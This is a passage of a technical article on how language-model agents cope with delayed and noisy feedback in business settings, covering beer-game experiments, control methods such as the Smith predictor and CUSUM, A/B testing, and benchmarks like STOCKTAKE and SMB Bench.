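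The researchers had the model answer 10 or 100 times for each order and used the most common answer, but the runs differed about as much as before. This suggests that random answers were not the whole problem. The researchers conclude that the model lacks a stable way of managing stock, and mention overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer already on the way as systematic errors.

Two other changes worked better. The first was a budget that limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which prevents the largest panic orders. It lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. In the comparison with the 22% saving, the standard deviation also fell from 26% to 12% of the average, and the worst game cost 45% less. Setting the budget requires an estimate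 of total demand, which the researchers knew but a real shop would have to guess. If the guess is too low, the agent can't respond when demand does rise.

The second change was further training of Qwen-3 4B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a task. One shared model learned from all four positions in games with random demand. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the cost of its worst game from 2,847 to 1,353, and the standard deviation from 26% to 13% of the average. The most effective version scored each order by the agent's costs from that week to the end of the game, so an order placed in week 5 scored lower if it caused a surplus in week 15. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain did worse than it had without the further training.

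Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested models from DeepSeek and OpenAI in a version of the beer game where customer purchases vary randomly between zero and eight cases and the agents know this. Order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the supply chain, depending on the models. The researchers also fitted an ordering rule much like Sterman's and found that the agents gave too little weight in every condition to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

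On average, the models' orders varied much less than people's. The mean variance was between 29 and 58 for the four groups of models, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 for two groups of human players. But a few extreme human teams account for most of that difference. The median variance was between 12 and 23 for the models, compared with 20 and 31 for the human groups, so a typical team of models was only somewhat steadier than a typical human team.

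When Jiang and colleagues gave a more capable model to only the wholesaler, only the distributor or only the manufacturer, that agent's own costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. Upgrading all four agents helped, and so did showing them each other's stocks and unfilled orders.

Skill at one-off decisions doesn't carry over to a series of linked decisions either. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 largely avoided common human biases when they chose how much stock to hold for a single day. Both still did poorly on the bullwhip effect, where earlier orders affect later ones.

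Instructions can also raise or lower a model's gain without mentioning it. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, told agents to be risk-averse, neutral or willing to take risks. The risk-averse agents ordered extra to avoid running out, and their chain had the strongest bullwhip effect, while the neutral agents' chain had the weakest. An operator who writes "never run out of stock" may therefore get swings between shortage and surplus.

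This evidence suggests that language models make the same mistake as people, but in a milder form. Today's strongest models are much more capable than the ones tested and may do better. All of these models' training data probably included descriptions of the beer game, so a good score in it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a delay that nobody has pointed out.

### What steadies a loop, and at what price

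The simplest remedy is to take smaller steps. In the shop, a gain of 0.04 is safe for a seven-day lag and remains stable even if the lag turns out to be 30 days, although the cost would then overshoot. Small steps also limit the damage when the agent corrects a gap that was only noise. But they slow the correction, so the cost per order gets within $1 of the target only around day 45, and the shop overpays for every order until then.

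The agent can also act less often. If it makes one full correction on day 7 and then changes nothing until day 15, its next reading will reflect the new bid. In the example, this closes the whole gap by day 8. Real readings are noisy, though, and a week-old cohort has only about 13 orders on record at the lower purchase rate. A cost estimate from one such cohort is typically off by about $16, which is more than the gap itself. Keeping each bid for 15 days would let the agent average eight cohorts and reduce the typical error to about $6, but it would then react more slowly to anything new.

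A third option is for the agent to take its last reading and add the expected effect of every change it has made since. On day 8 it still reads a gap of $10, but it cut the cost by $3 the day before, so the remaining gap must be $7. With a gain of 0.3, it cuts $2.10 instead of another $3. The cost falls smoothly and is within $1 of the target on day 14, with the same gain that caused the growing swings in the first table.

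This requires the agent to know what its changes do. That is easy when it lowers a bid, because the new price per click is visible at once, but it usually can't know in advance how a new product photo will affect orders.

In many experiments that Sterman reviews, people ignored their supply line even when they could see it. Long and colleagues found that giving language models figures on beer in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. It is probably safer for ordinary software, rather than the model, to keep a log of changes and subtract their expected effects, then give the model a single adjusted gap.

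### Predicting the delayed effect

The Smith predictor, which Otto Smith published in 1957 for industrial processes with long delays, is a general method for handling delayed feedback. The controller uses a model of the process to predict its present state, including the effects of all recent actions, and the delayed reading that should arrive now. It acts on the predicted present state and uses the actual reading only to check the predicted one. It adds any difference between the two readings to its estimate of the present state, so it doesn't react to a reading that matches the prediction.

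In the shop, the agent cuts the cost from $60 to $57 on day 7, so it expects to read $57 on day 15 for the cohort from day 8. If the reading is $57, the agent has already accounted for it. If it is $62, something else has raised the cost by $5. The method can also handle gradual effects, such as a price change that takes two weeks to alter what customers buy, as long as the model describes the buildup correctly.

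With a perfect model, the loop behaves as if its readings were fresh, and a gain of 1 closes the gap in one step. An error in the assumed lag can make the cost swing instead. Suppose the agent uses a gain of 1 and believes that its readings are six days old when they are seven days old. On day 7 it makes the full $10 cut, and the cost is $50 on day 8, as intended. On day 14 the agent reads $60, which is the cost from day 7, but it believes the figure is from day 8, after the cut. It concludes that costs have risen again and cuts another $10, which takes the cost to $40. It reverses this cut the next day, but both changes later mislead it in the same way. The cost reaches $70 on day 30 and $80 on day 37, and the swings keep growing.

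A smaller gain makes the method much less sensitive to errors. With a gain of 0.3, the same one-day error makes the cost undershoot the target by about $1 before it settles. An agent in a real shop should therefore combine prediction with small corrections, since a new product such as the sofas can lengthen the lag without warning.

None of these methods shortens the feedback delay. In every version of the example, the shop pays $60 per order for a week before the agent sees any sign of a problem.

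### Cooldown periods in cloud computing

Website operators have long had this problem with automatic systems such as cloud autoscalers, which add servers when a site gets busy and remove them when traffic falls. Suppose a site has 10 servers and needs 14, and each new one takes three minutes to start. An autoscaler that checks every minute and orders the missing four each time will order 12 before the first four are running. The site ends up with 22 servers, and the autoscaler may then remove too many.

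The usual solution is a cooldown period, a fixed time after each change during which the autoscaler makes no others. The default is 300 seconds in the simplest kind of scaling policy on Amazon's cloud. The program orders four servers, waits until they are running and then checks the load again. Amazon's more elaborate policies count servers that are still starting up. If the site turns out to need 16 servers while those four are starting, such a policy orders only two more.

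A cooldown is easy to set up because the operator needs only a rough upper limit on the delay, not a model of what each action does. But a fixed wait blocks responses to real emergencies as well as to the late effects of the last change. If traffic doubles one minute into a five-minute cooldown, the site may be overloaded for the other four. By default, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, therefore adds capacity without such a wait but reduces it only to the highest level it calculated was necessary in the past five minutes. The spare capacity costs a little money, but it lowers the risk of a shortage that could make the site unusable.

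The shop's operator could set a similar rule. The agent would make no routine changes for at least eight days after each bid change, by which time the first cohort under the new bid is a week old. The agent could still pause an ad immediately if its link stops working, because the agent can check a link without waiting for orders.

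## How to tell a bad day from a bad trend

An agent with fresh, complete data can still make its results worse by correcting for random misses. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel and a marble. An operator holds the funnel over a target drawn on paper and drops the marble through it many times. The marble comes to rest in a slightly different place each time. The operator can leave the funnel alone or move it after each drop to make up for the last miss.

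Suppose the marble lands 3 cm too far right by chance, and the operator moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. The next drop starts 3 cm off target and has its own random miss. Each miss now combines two independent errors, and their variances add. If drops from a fixed funnel have a variance of σ², correcting every miss in full doubles it to 2σ². Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, a guide to simulating 1,000 drops under each strategy, gives the same two figures.

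The shop's agent overreacts to noise if it tries to bring in exactly 20 orders every day. Assume for now that there is no lag, so the agent sees each cohort's complete count the same evening. After a day with 14 orders, it raises the budget by $300 to buy six more. But the 14 orders were bad luck, so the next day's expected count is 26. Adjusting this way every day raises the standard deviation of daily orders from 4.5 to 6.3, which also makes the agent's data harder to read.

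### What a smaller correction costs

An agent with a gain of k corrects only that fraction of each miss. Let m be the distance that past corrections have moved the average from the target, and e the day's chance error. The agent reads a miss of m + e, so the next day's distance is

m − k(m + e) = (1 − k)m − ke

Once the variance of m has settled at some value V, it must be the same on both days. Therefore V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k). Adding the day's own noise gives

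output variance = σ² + kσ²/(2 − k) = 2σ²/(2 − k)

A gain of 0.1 adds about 5% to the variance, and a gain of 0.3 adds 18%. A gain of 1.5, which an agent could reach by underestimating how strongly orders respond to the budget, quadruples the variance. As the gain approaches 2, the variance grows without limit. These figures assume fresh readings, and delayed readings would add further swings.

Another of Deming's strategies is to place the funnel wherever the last marble landed. An agent does the same if it sets each day's budget at $50 for each of the previous day's orders, so that the shop spends only what its sales seem to justify. Nothing then pulls the budget back toward $1,000. A run of bad luck shrinks it, and a single day without orders sets it to zero, which ends the campaign. The chance of this happening within a year is about 90%, even if the ads never get worse. Deming called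 changes "tampering" when they make a process worse because nobody has studied why its results vary. The Deming Institute lists basing new budgets on past budget variances as an everyday example.

### When the agent should correct

In Deming's experiment, the funnel moves only when the operator moves it, but a market may move on its own. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that Deming's lesson seldom applies to industries with continuous processes, where active control had worked very well for decades. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, used simple examples to show that the best amount of correction depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds and the costs.

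Suppose the shop's true average takes a small random step every day. Let c be the standard deviation of these steps, n the standard deviation of the daily noise, and W = c²/n². The gain that keeps orders closest to the target is

k* = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

If the average never moves, W is 0 and the best gain is 0, as with the funnel. If it moves by about one order a day, W is 1/20 and the best gain is 0.2. Making no corrections would then be a mistake, because after 100 days the average would typically be about 10 orders away from where it started. The agent therefore has to estimate how much of the variation in its data comes from real movement in the average.

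### Routine and exceptional variation

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked on the quality of telephone equipment, distinguished two kinds of variation. Routine variation comes from many small causes that are always present, such as which people happen to see an ad. There is no fault to find, so the shop can improve its results only by changing something permanent, such as the product or the page. Exceptional variation has a particular cause, such as a broken checkout page, which the agent should find and fix. SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* warns against the common assumption that every bad result has its own explanation, and gives the example of a month in which spending exceeds the budget by slightly more than the month before.

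Shewhart drew control limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average, and investigated only results outside them. For the shop, the limits are 20 ± 3 × 4.5, so the agent would investigate a day with 6 orders or fewer, or 34 or more. When nothing has changed, noise alone still produces such a day about once in 340 days, which is called a false alarm.

Less extreme days look alarming but are common. A day with 11 orders or fewer, about half the usual number, occurs by chance about once in 47 days. An agent that watches ten such campaigns will see such a day about every five days. If it looks for a reason each time, it will probably find one, because a competitor is usually running a sale and the agent has usually changed something recently.

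### Why the next day usually looks better

Days with 11 orders or fewer average about 10 orders, and the days right after them average 20, whatever the agent does. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next result.

Suppose the agent rewrites the ad's headline after every day with 11 orders or fewer. It does this about eight times a year, and orders seem to double almost every time. The agent's notes then contain eight apparent successes, and later runs that read them will rewrite headlines with more confidence. Conversely, if the agent tries something new after a day with 30 orders, the next day will probably be worse, and the agent may abandon a good idea.

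More cases of the same kind don't help, because each one repeats the same bias. The agent needs data on what happens after bad days when it does nothing. It could toss a coin after each bad day, rewrite the headline only on heads, and compare the days that follow heads with those that follow tails. With eight bad days a year the comparison would be rough, but an average of about 20 orders after tails would show that orders recover without a rewrite.

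### When simple limits are too tight

The figure of once in 47 days assumes that every day has the same expected number of orders. If the shop instead averages 22.4 orders on weekdays and 14 on Saturdays and Sundays, the overall average is still 20 a day, but the chance of 11 orders or fewer on a weekend day is 26%. An agent that uses the same limit every day will see such a day about every two weeks, nearly always at a weekend. The simplest solution is to compare Saturdays with Saturdays, and to treat holidays and sale periods separately.

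Daily results may also vary more than the square-root rule predicts, because the rule covers only random variation in whether each visitor buys. Weather, competitors' prices and the mix of people who see the ad can raise or lower the purchase rate for everyone on a given day. If these influences give the daily average a standard deviation of 4 orders, the total variance is 20 + 16 = 36 and the standard deviation is 6. About one day in 16 then has 11 orders or fewer.

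The agent should therefore measure the spread from the shop's own history instead of calculating it from the average, but a short history gives a poor estimate. In *Controlling the EWMA S2 Control Chart False Alarm Behavior*, Knoth (2021) found that for charts that monitor a process's variance, ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated starting level often leads to poor false-alarm performance. A new campaign needs wider limits than its first few weeks of data suggest.

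### Adding up small shortfalls

Control limits work poorly when the change is small but lasting. If the average falls to 16 orders, few single days look unusual, but the days taken together provide strong evidence of a drop. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up this evidence from day to day.

The agent first chooses the size of fall it wants to catch, here from 20 orders to 16. It then finds the count at which both averages are about equally plausible:

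(20 − 16) / ln(20/16) ≈ 18

A day with fewer than 18 orders is more likely if the average is now 16, and a day with 18 or more is more likely if it is still 20. Each evening, the agent updates a score:

new score = old score + 18 − today's orders, or zero if that is negative

Resetting to zero stops a long good period from hiding a later fall. With an alarm at a score of 19, the shop would have about one false alarm a year. The following ten days show how the rule works if the average falls after day 3:

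| Day | Orders | 18 minus orders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | +6 | 9 |
| 7 | 17 | +1 | 10 |
| 8 | 13 | +5 | 15 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 13 | +5 | 20 (alarm) |

Every day had more than 11 orders, so an agent that looked only for very bad days would have noticed nothing. The score was last at zero on day 3, which suggests the fall began around day 4. The agent can then check what it changed around that time instead of blaming its most recent action.

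Engineers use the same idea to restrain automatic controllers. Control Global's *Methods to assess whether a change warrants correction via controls* recommends a CUSUM filter that blocks a controller's adjustments until there is a statistically significant change in the data. The shop's operator could place such a filter between the language model and the ad platform, so that the model can't change a bid because of one bad day. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a method that uses feedback to correct predictable variation, then monitors the whole system, including the controller, for unexpected causes of variation.

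### How quickly an agent can notice a change

The detection delay is the time between a real change and the moment a monitoring rule signals it. A lower alarm threshold shortens this delay but causes more false alarms. For a well-designed rule, the trade-off is roughly

detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the average number of days between false alarms and D measures how different the new distribution is from the old one. For daily counts whose average changes from λ₀ to λ₁,

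D = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) + λ₀ − λ₁

D is the amount of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that an average day adds after the change. To keep false alarms γ days apart, the agent needs about ln(γ) of evidence, which takes about ln(γ)/D days to collect. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, no rule can have a much shorter worst-case delay.

| New average (was 20) | D | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one a month | Orders lost before the yearly rule's alarm |
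|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.10 | 57 days | 33 days | 114 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 14 days | 8 days | 55 |
| 14 | 1.01 | 6 days | 3 days | 35 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 2 days | 1 day | 19 |

The shop loses more orders to small falls than to large ones because small falls last much longer before the agent notices them. The 57 days for a fall of one-tenth is much longer than the 20 days in the earlier example without lag, because the agent in that example tested a single set of cohorts and knew when the fall might have begun. Here it has to keep watching without knowing when a fall will come, and still avoid false alarms for a year.

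The formula is only approximate when false alarms are as frequent as once a year. The CUSUM rule in the ten-day example does somewhat better for the fall it was designed to detect, a fall to 16 orders, which it detects in about ten days on average. It detects a fall to 10 in about three days. A rule that reacts to any single day with eight orders or fewer also detects a fall to 10 in about three days, with a false alarm about every 16 months, but it takes about 45 days to detect a fall to 16.

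Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one false alarm a year to one in ten years delays the detection of a fall to 16 by about five days. The reduction matters for an agent with ten campaigns, which would otherwise have about ten false alarms a year.

In the actual shop, the feedback lag adds to the detection delay. If the agent counts each cohort after a week, which worked best in the earlier comparison, it takes about 24 days, rather than 14, to detect a fall to 16.

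### Testing every day

An agent often has to judge whether one option is better than another, such as whether a new page sells more than the old one. Suppose it shows each page to half the visitors and runs a significance test with a 5% false positive rate, meaning that it finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. That rate applies to one test on a date chosen in advance. If the agent tests every evening and stops as soon as the result is significant, each test adds another chance of a false positive. With two identical pages, the chance of at least one is about 19% after 10 evenings, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% if the agent keeps testing indefinitely.

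Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate at 5% however often the agent looks. In one version, the agent starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on which page the next order will come from. It gains 9% of its money if the order comes from the new page and loses 9% if it comes from the old one. If the pages are equally good, the bet is fair, so the average amount of money stays at $1. A bettor who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The agent can therefore check its money every hour and adopt the new page as soon as it has $20.

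The bet is less likely to detect a real improvement by a given date than a single test on that date. Suppose the old page brings 10 orders a day and the new one 12. A single test on day 34 would detect the improvement 80% of the time. The bet reaches $20 by then only about two-thirds of the time, though in about three cases out of ten it does so by day 17. The factors 1.09 and 0.91 are the best choice for an improvement of exactly 20%, and a bet that allows for other sizes would usually take longer.

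A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, which is acceptable for a monitor that runs for years. An anytime-valid test is better suited to a single decision about a new page because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### Why a simultaneous control group helps

Even a perfect test of whether orders have changed doesn't show why they changed. Suppose the agent puts up a new page on Monday, and a competitor starts a large sale the same day. Orders fall from 20 a day to 14. The fall is real, and a CUSUM would soon detect it, but the agent may wrongly attribute it to the new page and remove the page.

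If half the visitors had kept seeing the old page, the competitor's sale would have affected both groups. Each would have placed about 7 orders a day instead of 10, and the agent would have had no reason to blame the page. The control group has to run at the same time, with visitors assigned at random, because otherwise an outside event could affect the groups differently.

Splitting the visitors between the two pages can make the comparison less noisy. Over 20 days, the agent can show the old page for 10 days and then the new one for 10, or show each page to half the visitors throughout. Either way, each page brings about 200 orders. With the extra day-to-day variation from the earlier example, the difference in orders has a standard deviation of about 27 when the pages run one after the other, but 20 when they run at the same time, because the influences that both groups share cancel out.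 Regression to the mean cancels out too, since both groups recover equally after a bad day.

A control group works only if the agent's action doesn't affect it. If two ads draw on the same budget, raising the bid for one leaves less money for the other, so the test itself makes the control group do worse. Visitors may also compare prices with each other, and a shop can't easily order two different amounts of stock for the same shelf. For changes that affect the whole shop, the agent has to compare different time periods and accept that an outside event may explain the result.

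### How language models react to noisy series

*Demand forecasting behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) tests whether people react more to the latest figure when it contains more information. Participants predicted the next value of a demand series in which each value was a true level plus random noise. In one condition, the noise had a standard deviation of 10 and the true level never moved. In another, the noise was the same, but the level also took a random step each period, with a standard deviation of 40.

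The researchers estimated what fraction of each forecast error people added to their next forecast. The formula for k* gives the ideal fraction, which is 0 for the stable series and 0.94 for the unstable one. The original participants' fractions were 0.39 and 0.70, so they reacted to noise in the stable series and adjusted too little in the unstable one. *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes repeats of these two conditions with 274 students at two American universities, who showed the same pattern.

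Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave the task to 11 language models. Each model played 67 simulated managers, who saw the demand figures for the latest 30 weeks and forecast the following week, for 50 rounds. All 11 overreacted in the stable series and underreacted in the unstable one, though by very different amounts:

| Forecaster | Stable series (ideal 0) | Unstable series (ideal 0.94) |
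|---|---|---|
| People, original study | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| People, Texas repeat | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| People, Michigan repeat | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every model reacted less than people did, but the human figures they use, 0.59 and 0.89, are higher than those from the original study and its repeats. Compared with the lower figures, Llama reacted about as much as people, and Qwen slightly more in the stable series.

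GPT-4 reacted weakly in both conditions, so its larger problem was missing real change. If forecasts depended only on these fractions, GPT-4's typical error would be 4% above the best possible in the stable series and 30% above in the unstable one. The same calculation for the original human participants gives 11% and 3%, which fits the finding by Kremer and colleagues that people lose more accuracy in stable settings. An operator who worries only about overreaction might tell such a model to react less, making it even slower to detect that customers have left.

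The usual explanation for the human pattern is "system neglect", which means that people focus on the latest signal and pay too little attention to the kind of system that produced it. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) found the same in earlier experiments, where overreaction was most common in stable settings with noisy signals. A shop with 20 orders a day and loyal customers is such a setting.

Some models react much more strongly when they have to act on a number than when they only have to predict it. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B order stock for 15 rounds. The instructions gave the distribution of each round's demand, for example any number from 1 to 300 with equal probability, so the last round's demand contained no useful information and the best order never changed. In one condition, GPT-4o moved its order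 toward the last demand figure 82.5% of the time after the smallest misses and every time after the largest. People in the comparison data left their orders unchanged in most of these cases.

Part of this could be regression to the mean. The models' answers were partly random, so after an unusually low order, the next one tends to be higher whatever demand was. But demand varied very widely, so this is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's orders followed demand every time. In its written reasons, GPT-4 also described small deviations as "new trends." When the researchers added the formula for the best order to the instructions, GPT-4o followed it almost perfectly, but GPT-4 still made its own adjustments and sometimes moved further from the best order over time.

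None of these models is current, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded models that reason at length before answering. Newer models may well be better at recognizing noise, especially if they can run a statistical test in code. The results are still a reason to test a model on series with known properties before giving it a budget. An operator can generate a stable series and a drifting one in a few minutes and measure the model's gain on each.

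### A clinical agent that revised itself

An agent can also react to noise by rewriting its own instructions. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, built on the language model Llama 3.1 70B, that looks for symptoms in doctors' notes. The system started with only the name of a symptom. In each of seven rounds, it classified 200 notes, compared its answers with those of clinicians, wrote explanations of its mistakes and used them to revise its instructions. The researchers checked each version on 200 other notes.

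They scored the versions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The last version did worse than the first for all three symptoms:

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1, first round | F1, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

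For brain fog, the share of real cases that the system found swung between 0% and 100%. The system tightened its instructions to avoid false alarms, missed real cases, then loosened the instructions too far. Only about six of the 200 notes mentioned brain fog, so a single case changed the share found by about 17 percentage points. Because the symptom was so rare, accuracy was still at least 95% in the two rounds when the system found no cases. Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its score fell more than chest pain's.

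The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that stepped in whenever a round brought no improvement and told the system to try another direction. For brain fog, this raised the best F1 to 0.47 on the notes the system learned from, but the score on the other notes was zero because the system had fitted its instructions to a handful of cases.

The second remedy was to let all seven rounds finish and then keep the version with the best score on the first set of notes. This avoided the collapse, and for two of the three symptoms the results beat word lists compiled by experts. But for all three it kept the first round's version, so it worked by discarding every revision. For brain fog, it also missed a better version from the second round, which scored 0.44 on the other notes.

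The system saw the same 200 notes in every round, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of daily noise. A business agent gets new data each day, which makes it harder to overfit to one set of cases but adds random variation. The safer procedure is similar in both settings. The operator keeps using the old instructions, runs the new ones on the same incoming cases, and switches only after the new ones have done better on enough cases the agent did not use when writing them.

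## How language-model agents respond in simulated businesses

An agent that loses money after its market changes may have missed the change, blamed the wrong cause, or responded too weakly, too strongly or too late. Better monitoring would help an agent that misses changes, but not one that sees them and orders the wrong amount of stock. In a live business, the final profit rarely shows which mistake the agent made. In a simulation, researchers know what happened each day and can test other decisions against the same events.

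### Noticing trouble

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts a language model in charge of one product at an electronics importer for 26 weeks. The agent starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Every week it reads a report, decides how much to order and writes a few sentences explaining why. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each sale missed for lack of stock costs $20, and each unit in stock or on its way costs $1 a week.

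The agent cannot directly see six kinds of disruption: a shift in demand, a failure of the cheapest supplier, a spike in freight prices, a jammed port, a drop in product quality and a closure of the Suez Canal. It sees only symptoms, some of which are misleading. The number of ships passing through the canal falls just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure, and the supplier's scorecard shows a grade one step too high. The simulator fixes all the disruptions and readings before the game starts, so every agent faces the same ones, and an agent's decisions affect only how much the disruptions cost.

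Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two programs. One of them, the simple rule, ignores every symptom and orders enough each week to bring its units in stock and on the way to a total of about 93. That covers four weeks of normal demand plus a margin for chance. The rule therefore counts its whole supply line, as the best beer game players do.

The reference policy receives the same weekly report as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, tests each action on a short list in all of them and picks the cheapest. Some earlier benchmarks used reference policies that had access to the hidden problems, which made it impossible to tell whether an agent had lost money through ignorance or through bad decisions. This policy has a smaller advantage over the agent, because it is given the true probability of each event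 while the language model gets only a description in words.

The skill score places the agent's cost between those of the two programs:

skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) / (simple rule's cost − reference policy's cost)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and a score of 1 means it matched the reference policy. To measure noticing separately, a small language model read the agents' weekly explanations and listed the problems each explanation described as current. Each agent played the same 50 games, which contained 283 disruptions.

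| Model | Disruptions noticed | Average delay in noticing | Average skill | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at detection, but the two that were fastest at it did worse than the simple rule, which involves no detection. DeepSeek beat the simple rule in more than half of its games, but it lost so much in its bad games that its average was the lowest.

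The instructions made trouble easier to notice because they described all six kinds and explained which figures in the report reflect each one. An agent running a real shop gets no such list, so these detection rates are probably higher than an operator should expect.

### Ordering too little and buying too much protection

In one game, the port was jammed from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose in week 20. Claude Sonnet 5 saw the queue growing in week 16 and put off its sea order until conditions improved. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because it counted the 104 units on the way as four to five weeks of supply. Those units were held up by the jam it had already noticed. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders during the jam, and they arrived after the port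 cleared.

Players of the beer game tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received. The agent in this game remembered them but acted as if they would arrive on time. An agent's list of pending actions therefore needs realistic arrival dates as well as quantities. Even so, the agent spent $8,539, less than the simple rule's $9,101 but well above the reference policy's $6,932, for a skill score of 0.26.

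DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5 of another game. It diagnosed the closure correctly, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week. In week 6 it correctly wrote that the canal was reopening, but it had already paid for these measures. Its costs stayed high through week 8, and it finished the game with a skill score of −1.45.

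The same model can make both kinds of mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule in nine games, and in each of them it spent more on air freight than the difference between its result and the rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so the agent was mostly overspending on real problems rather than reacting to noise.

GPT-5.4 rarely used its protective tools. In 87% of the games with a freight spike it never locked in its freight rate, and in 63% of the games with a quality failure it never inspected a delivery, although it mentioned these problems in its explanations. Deb and Krishnan count this as a failure to act on problems the model had identified, but GPT-5.4 had the best score. An inspection costs $40 and saves about 70% of the faulty units, which make up about 6% of a bad delivery. In a delivery of 20 units, that is less than one unit,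 worth at most about $29 in avoided rework and lost sales, so skipping the inspection can be the right choice even when the model has correctly diagnosed the problem.

Agents often ran out of stock even when they diagnosed the problem correctly. In games with long port jams, this happened in 34% to 43% of the correctly diagnosed weeks. Deb and Krishnan warn against blaming all of this on inaction, because severe weeks are both easier to notice and harder to get through. Every model ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). A stockout may also result from an order the agent placed, or didn't place, several weeks earlier.

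### Tracing a loss to the agent's own actions

The agents in STOCKTAKE never caused the disruptions they faced. The task is harder when an agent's own earlier decision caused the disruption, because the agent has to look for the cause in its own records as well as in the market. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* with SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler.

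The agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products over a 90-day quarter. It sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers that order regularly. It starts each morning with a fresh context but can read the business records and its own notes. If it expects to run short, it can turn on cover for a customer, which means the business automatically buys any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

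Each of six businesses runs in three versions that look identical on the first day. In a normal quarter, a short delivery doesn't affect what the customer orders later. In a customer-loss quarter, customers order less in the weeks after a short delivery, and the business loses two-thirds of their orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. In a supplier-shock quarter, customers react the same way, and the cheapest supplier becomes less reliable from day 21.

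Bansal and colleagues examined nine models over 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In only 12 of those 69 (3.7% of all quarters), it also covered all six customers within three mornings of writing this.

In 26 quarters, Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection between short deliveries and falling orders, but it never extended cover to all customers within three days of doing so. Orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand. It turned on cover on day 71, after recording that orders had collapsed following short deliveries.

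In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause quickly. It covered two of its six customers on day 2. On day 10, it saw that those two were still ordering as much as before, while orders from the other four had fallen by almost half. It covered the other four that morning. The first two had served as a simultaneous control group, though the agent hadn't chosen them at random.

The 3.7% probably makes the agents look worse than they were. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had covered every customer and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of the products that customers ordered, so neither had much left to correct. The written evidence is also incomplete, because most AI companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning. In 91 cases, two models wrote in their notes why they had held back an order, but none of the summaries included the reason.

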